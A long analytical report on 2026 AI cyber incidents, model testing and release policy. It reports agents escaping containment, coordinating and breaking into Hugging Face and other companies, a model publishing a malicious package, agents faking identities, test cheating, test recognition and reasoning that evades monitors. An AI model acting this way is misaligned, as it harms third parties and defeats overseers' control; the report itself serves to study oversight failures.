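Mythos Preview has the lowest rate, 7.8%, which supports Anthropic's claim about the model's conduct with outside evidence. But that is 26 times its rate of destructive action in Anthropic's own test, partly because cheating includes forbidden shortcuts that harm nobody. Small differences in this table mean little. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and with that many runs, chance alone can shift a rate by about three percentage points either way. The three OpenAI models show no clear improvement from one release to the next.

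### Models that recognise tests

All these rates reflect how a model would behave at work only if it behaves the same way in tests, which is less certain when it can tell the two apart. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was in a test. The model often did not mention this in its reasoning. When outside testers asked it to distinguish real work from test versions of the same tasks, it was right 78% of the time, slightly more often than Opus 4.6.

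Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) on a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning referred to being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

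How much this could distort a result depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random half of its test runs and behaved perfectly in those, its rate of misbehaviour in the other half would be twice the measured rate. Astra's 0.17% would become 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. But recognition may not be random. A model might recognise exactly the runs with the most tempting opportunities to misbehave, because those look the most contrived. The measured rate could then be close to zero however the model would behave in real use.

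A model can also look worse than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's simulation, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be artificial, and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the project was not real, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real projects. AISI does not yet know how much this suspicion influenced the attacks and is running further experiments. It also notes that other developers' models have wrongly declared real environments to be simulated before taking out-of-scope actions, so a model that attacks only when it believes its target is simulated could still attack a real one.

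OpenAI tried to measure the effect of test awareness in its replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI could not exclude cases where a model recognised the test without writing anything about it.

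Written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, that Astra has more control over what it writes there, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It expects monitors to catch many severe actions without seeing the reasoning, but deliberately poor work is much harder to tell from an honest mistake that way.

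This makes OpenAI's own comparison harder to interpret, because its monitor judged the replayed coding tasks by reading the models' reasoning. Flags may have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the reasoning revealed less. That probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since an attack on a planted server shows up in a model's commands regardless of what it writes in its reasoning. But if this trend continues in future models, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its present monitors. Developers would then learn less about p from staged releases, because they rely on those monitors to see what agents do in real work.

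## Incidents in which models went beyond their instructions

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had targeted real people or companies. The tests measured how good the models were at hacking, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that come with the public versions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model has to exploit one specified flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on its tasks. OpenAI intended to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents, and told the agents that using any route other than the specified flaw would count as a failure. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and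 to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks had no solution, because nobody could have exploited the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

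OpenAI let three outside investigators study what the agents had done, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave notes for others in a shared software store. Three hours after the first note, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, let each other veto risky steps, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group.

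Most of this work resulted from a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates the secret text that proves success, and they could have submitted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

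In its own account, OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier runs. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for roughly 60%, and finding solutions or earlier runs for roughly 30%. An AI model assigned these labels and the investigators had no time to check them closely, so the split is uncertain. The two motives also overlap, since the record of an earlier run could reveal both a solution and how it was scored.

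On 10 July, one agent found 14 working logins belonging to Hugging Face users, which were already exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They took four private code repositories, parts of private datasets, and credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They also proposed a change to a private repository, but it never reached the live product. Two other victims were a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose rented machine the agents took over as a relay, and the holder of an account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name.

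The agents do not seem to have wanted to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, another avoided restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

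This behaviour exposes a weakness in the earlier multiplication, which treats each task as a separate chance of overstepping. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but they were 58% of those that used the message board. Agents already trying to cheat were more likely to find the board, which explains part of the difference. But more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. An agent was probably more likely to overstep once others had, and the shared logins made its attempt more likely to succeed. Tests that run one agent at a time would miss both effects.

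### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files online. It had no internet access, so it tried to break into the shared software store to reach them. By 26 May, agents had got online through the store, and around that time an internal team noticed forbidden internet use and messages between agents. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.

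On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force in the early hours of 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI contacted the company the following day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to agents moving through its own internal systems. Some of them ran on a different research model and had used keys left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control. While investigating,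 staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. The two companies connected their cases on 20 July, nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers.

These events weaken Anthropic's earlier argument that catching a few of many attempts would probably be enough. Staff at OpenAI caught several attempts, but the evaluations continued. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Monitoring therefore reduces harm only if the people who see an alarm recognise what it means and have the authority to stop the work.

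OpenAI has since shut down ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It now runs high-risk agents in more strictly isolated machines behind two independent layers of network control. It has also extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made that claim after learning what behaviour to look for, and the monitors depend partly on written reasoning that has become less revealing in newer models.

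Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed off-limits systems like this more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In the ExploitGym tests, agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to reason. Persistence helps a model find difficult flaws, but here it also kept agents working after every permitted route had failed.

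### Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real company's systems, affecting three companies in all. Each time, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in an environment supplied by the testing company Irregular. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was in fact open, and the prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

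Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on, in two cases after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 went much further, publishing a malicious package in the public registry for Python software in the expectation that the fictional company would install it. It needed an e-mail address to open an account there, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found an e-mail provider that did not require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to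 get further into its systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

The third model, an unreleased research version, could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

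Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the three companies four days later. The two it reached had not noticed anything. It has promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its suppliers' environments more rigorously. It thinks a prompt that clearly listed the systems in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

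Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is a fair description of the research model's mistake, since it had been given false information and stopped when it found out. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model knew it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 falls in between, and Anthropic says the model's conduct fell short whatever it believed about its surroundings. The newest model behaved best, but in a single run of a different exercise, which is very little evidence that later models are safer.

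### Live internet access at AISI

In the British case, AISI had given the agents internet access and a cybersecurity challenge to solve. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These totals do not show which model is more likely to overstep, because they also depend on how many runs each model had and how many actions came from the same run.

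In the most striking case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post *Incident Report*, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm. Still, the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*).

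AISI ended the tests and quarantined the environments. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. That omission probably mattered, because in AISI's later simulation GPT-6 Astra attacked far less often under a more explicit ban. But clear rules are not always enough. OpenAI's agents knew they were supposed to use only the specified flaw and attacked Hugging Face anyway.

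### Kimi K3 and the answer key

A milder case involved Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing the model's defensive skills independently of AISI, using AISI's free sandbox software (Insurance Journal, 2026). A configuration error had left the internet connection open. The model downloaded the benchmark's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub and read the solution instead of solving the task (The Next Web, 2026).

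Kimi K3 did not attack any other company, and the only known damage was a spoiled test. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes a dispute over how much to blame the model and how much to blame the configuration. Downloading a public file through an open connection is much less serious than breaking into a company, but it resembles the first stage of the Hugging Face case, in which agents with a hard task looked for a shortcut outside it. Frontier's researchers also worried that anyone can run this model without the safeguards a developer can place around a closed one.

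### Why vetting customers does not help

The organisations that ran these tests were two leading AI developers, a specialist testing company, a government institute and a security start-up. All would be strong candidates for access to a restricted model. Stricter vetting would not have prevented these incidents, because vetting is meant to keep out people who want to do harm, and nobody at these organisations wanted their agents to attack anyone.

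The same could happen to a vetted customer, because the honesty of its staff does not affect what an agent does when it cannot complete a task. Suppose the e-mail company gets access to a restricted model and asks an agent to prove that a suspected flaw in the attachment library is exploitable. If the flaw is not exploitable, the agent has an impossible task, much like those in ExploitGym. It might report failure, or it might look for a similar program to attack on somebody else's server.

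A developer could instead examine how applicants contain and supervise their agents. That would address the right problem, but containment and supervision are hard to get right. OpenAI had isolated environments, monitoring tools and staff on call, and its agents still used the message board for weeks before the attack.

Vetted users may also receive a version with fewer safeguards, which the incidents suggest could add substantially to the risk. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the three incidents. Some of these protections, especially the classifiers that block requests for exploits, hinder legitimate security work, so vetted teams have good reason to want them removed. Other protections need not interfere much. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the software and standing instructions from its products could make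 agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face transcripts that OpenAI tested. A developer could keep these protections for vetted users while removing the classifiers that block their work.

### How much the cases say about ordinary use

The published figures on these incidents don't give a rate for ordinary work, and they can't be compared directly. Anthropic reported six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI reported 10 out of 122, or about one in 12, which is almost 2,000 times as high. But Anthropic counted successful break-ins, whereas AISI counted unsanctioned actions that failed. AISI's agents also all had live internet access, while Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have obtained it but did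 not say how many actually had an open connection. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched in the Hugging Face case, so an exact rate can't be calculated there.

The known cases are concentrated in cyber tests partly because that is where people looked. Anthropic's review covered only its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's earliest warnings came from other kinds of work, such as the spreadsheet task, so the behaviour also occurs in models that have not been told to hack. Customers could easily miss similar cases, because few companies review transcripts on this scale and two of the victims in Anthropic's cases had not detected a real intrusion. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious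 ones.

For now, the organisations whose agents misbehaved write most of the accounts, and even the outside investigation at OpenAI had limited independence. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

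Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a routine test. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

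## How laboratories decided whom to release to

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety policies that promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic has none. Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, almost five months before OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached its top threshold. The written policies therefore explain only part of what the companies did.

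### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI has also described High as the ability to build working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites.

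A model reaches Critical if it can either develop zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Since a High model may already be able to break into a well-defended system, the boundary between the two levels depends largely on how many systems count as "many" and how little human help counts as none.

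Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have effective safeguards against misuse. Before it uses such a model on a large scale internally, it must also have safeguards against misalignment. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and senior management can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees the decision.

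OpenAI and its critics have already disagreed about what High requires. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts accused the company of skipping the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Both sides can find support in the framework, which uses that phrase to describe one of the risks but does not repeat the condition in its list of required safeguards. Fortune noted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seem to have met the condition anyway.

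### Anthropic's changed position on pausing

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would have matching safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic backed this with a commitment to pause development. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

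Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold or only come close, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The American government had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness. Some safeguards for the most capable models might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found nobody could yet protect a model's parameters against a top-priority operation by the world's best state hackers.

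The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks. The policy's record of changes since February doesn't mention adding or removing a cyber threshold, so Anthropic was not following one of its own when it withheld Mythos Preview in April.

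Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

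Neither promise helps much with a cyber-capable model. "Highly capable" refers to a model that can automate AI research, so skill at hacking alone would not qualify a model. The promises also don't cover the situation Anthropic expected in cybersecurity, where rivals are only months behind and may release their models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would decide those case by case.

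The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up hard barriers to release and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview weakens this criticism a little, because no rule required it. But a company can abandon voluntary restraint at any time without breaking a promise that outsiders could point to. Version 3 does require Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why their benefits justify those risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it.

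OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements in response to a rival's release. The Decoder reported that the company may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise.

### A small circle or thousands of verified users

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It thought the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous answers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to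 open-source security groups. Anthropic still aimed for wide release in the long term, but intended to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

A week later OpenAI took what looked like the opposite approach. It opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that no central body should decide who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI preferred to rely on identity checks and other objective criteria, which it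 hoped to automate.

The contrast was smaller than it looked, because most of those thousands of users received existing models with fewer refusals, while GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.4-Cyber was also a more permissive version of a model that the public already had, whereas Mythos Preview was new and had no public version. OpenAI wrote in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for the broad release of current models, but that future models would need more extensive defences.

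Releasing a model to a small group can protect many people if its members maintain software that everyone uses. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It is also easier to check the security of 200 organisations than of thousands of individuals. But someone has to choose the members, and the choice affects their business. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies among the launch partners, could use a model that smaller competitors could not buy.

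Verified access is more likely to reach people like the volunteers who maintain the attachment library. But OpenAI cannot tell from an identity check how well an applicant supervises an agent, so it also wants to see how people use the models. It warned that it might limit access to the most permissive versions for customers who want it to keep no record of their work or who reach its models through another company's platform.

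By June the companies disagreed mostly about how fast to widen access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had been admitted or invited, at most one for every thousand who might need access. In October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's system by opening an expanded verification programme to which security teams can apply. It moved the Glasswing members into one of the programme's three tiers.

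OpenAI, by contrast, narrowed access as its models improved. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), and in November it gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers only. Both companies seem to have based access more on the strength of the model than on the philosophy they announced in April.

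### From missing safeguards to public release in a week

In its statement of 2 June, Anthropic said it had not released a model like Mythos Preview to everyone because doing so would require very robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the restricted Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 was slightly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April.

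Anthropic probably did not build those safeguards in seven days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, describes thousands of hours of tests in the weeks before the launch, in which the American government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff tried to defeat the model's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. So the safeguards must have existed in some form on 2 June, when Anthropic described them as still to come. Anthropic may have been waiting for the final results, or it may have had a higher standard in mind.

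The 12 June statement suggests that the standard did matter. Anthropic no longer wrote of preventing misuse outright. It thought that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company and that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch closely enough to shut down any that worked. To do this, it required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that these measures reduced Fable 5's risks to a level comparable with models already on the market. That standard is reasonable but easier to meet than the one in the earlier announcement, and it becomes easier still if other companies release riskier models.

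Anthropic also met only one of the two goals it described on 2 June, which were to make safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but many users complained that they blocked too much. Anthropic could accept this because it had a second product, Mythos, for people whose work the filters would block. The split let it release the model's general abilities without first finding a filter that can tell honest security work from an attack.

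The public release in June came nine weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. That would have been a short head start for defenders, who in the game described earlier needed about 19 weeks to ship a patch and get it installed everywhere. But if Fable 5's filters worked as intended, the head start did not fully end then, because vetted users still had cyber abilities that the public did not.

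### The US order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the American government requiring it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying immediately.

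The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix whatever was wrong with it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

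If that description is accurate, the dispute was about dual use. A maintainer would make the same request, and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A filter that blocked the request would stop attackers from disguising a search for flaws as repair work, but it would also block genuine repairs. Anthropic thought the finding did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases by the leading developers. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

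This account comes from the company affected by the order, so it may leave out evidence that officials did not share. Relations were already poor before the directive. In April, Anthropic and the government were in court over the government's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In its statement, Anthropic calls the directive a misunderstanding and does not connect the two disputes.

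The public had regained access to a model of this kind by September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, but the order still set a precedent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing members by how many people depended on their software. The government instead sorted users by citizenship, which would admit an American criminal and exclude a French maintainer of a widely used library.

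### Astra and the model's own conduct

Laboratories made all their decisions up to June mainly in response to the danger that people would misuse the models. From August onwards, OpenAI also considered what the models might do on their own.

On 7 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a different model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had already stopped some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned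 training run on hold for longer. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It based the rating partly on the browser and operating-system tests described earlier. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, the model found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

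It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level. It never stopped all work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls while it was unsure of the rating, and by the time it was sure, it had written new security requirements. The promise applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. On a strict reading, development should have stopped completely on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that the model had not yet received the rating and that the necessary controls were in place for the work that continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was by then rewriting the framework, while applying it at this level for the first time.

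OpenAI's safeguards for Astra addressed misuse and out-of-scope actions separately. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters as a further safeguard. It first gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to customers of Daybreak Blue, its access tier for defensive work. To limit out-of-scope actions, OpenAI trained the model to respect restrictions and added monitors that read its reasoning and stop suspicious activity.

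These monitors also apply to ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user can review the flagged action and continue, but the task stops for a company that connects to Astra through its own software. OpenAI decided who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities based on the risk of misuse, and it placed restrictions on everyone because of the risk from Astra's own conduct.

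GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the second kind of risk in isolation. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Releasing it only to vetted customers would not have solved that problem, for the reasons the Hugging Face case made clear.

OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, puts alignment tests and close monitoring at the internal-use stage, before a model reaches any customer.

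OpenAI went back to restricting access by user with GPT-6 Cyber. The model did well in its published test of scope, but its hacking skills were rated Critical, up from High for its predecessor. OpenAI was also seeing more attempts at misuse, some by groups trying to copy its models. On 5 November it gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised work such as building exploits, and planned to include all approved Red customers within weeks. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved Red customers the same day. The most trusted users thus get each new model first, while the previous one goes to a larger group.

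Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, Business Today reported in October. The table leaves out this launch because the restriction alone does not show whether Google was worried about its users or about the model.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Who received it | Stated or reported reason | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | Exceptional hacking skill, and safeguards not ready | Misuse |
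| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers at first | Fewer refusals, so OpenAI wanted to verify users | Misuse |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | The public | Safeguards made jailbreaks narrow or very expensive | Misuse |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Vetted partners | Same model without all of Fable's safeguards | Misuse |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | 12 June | Nobody | US directive, apparently over a jailbreak | Misuse |
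| GPT-6 Astra | September | The public, with advanced cyber work limited to testers at first | Critical rating | Both |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | September | No public release | Did not reliably stay within its scope | The model's conduct |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Critical rating and more attempts at misuse | Misuse |

The table lists Mythos Preview under misuse because Anthropic withheld it for its hacking skill, not its alignment risk. No decision in the table before September was based mainly on a model's own behaviour.

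### Commercial motives

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that critics have long seen such warnings as a strange form of marketing hype. Anthropic had plenty to gain from attention in 2026, when it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidential draft papers for a stock-market listing. The $100 million in credits was partly an investment, because it got some of the world's largest companies used to a model that would later cost them $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

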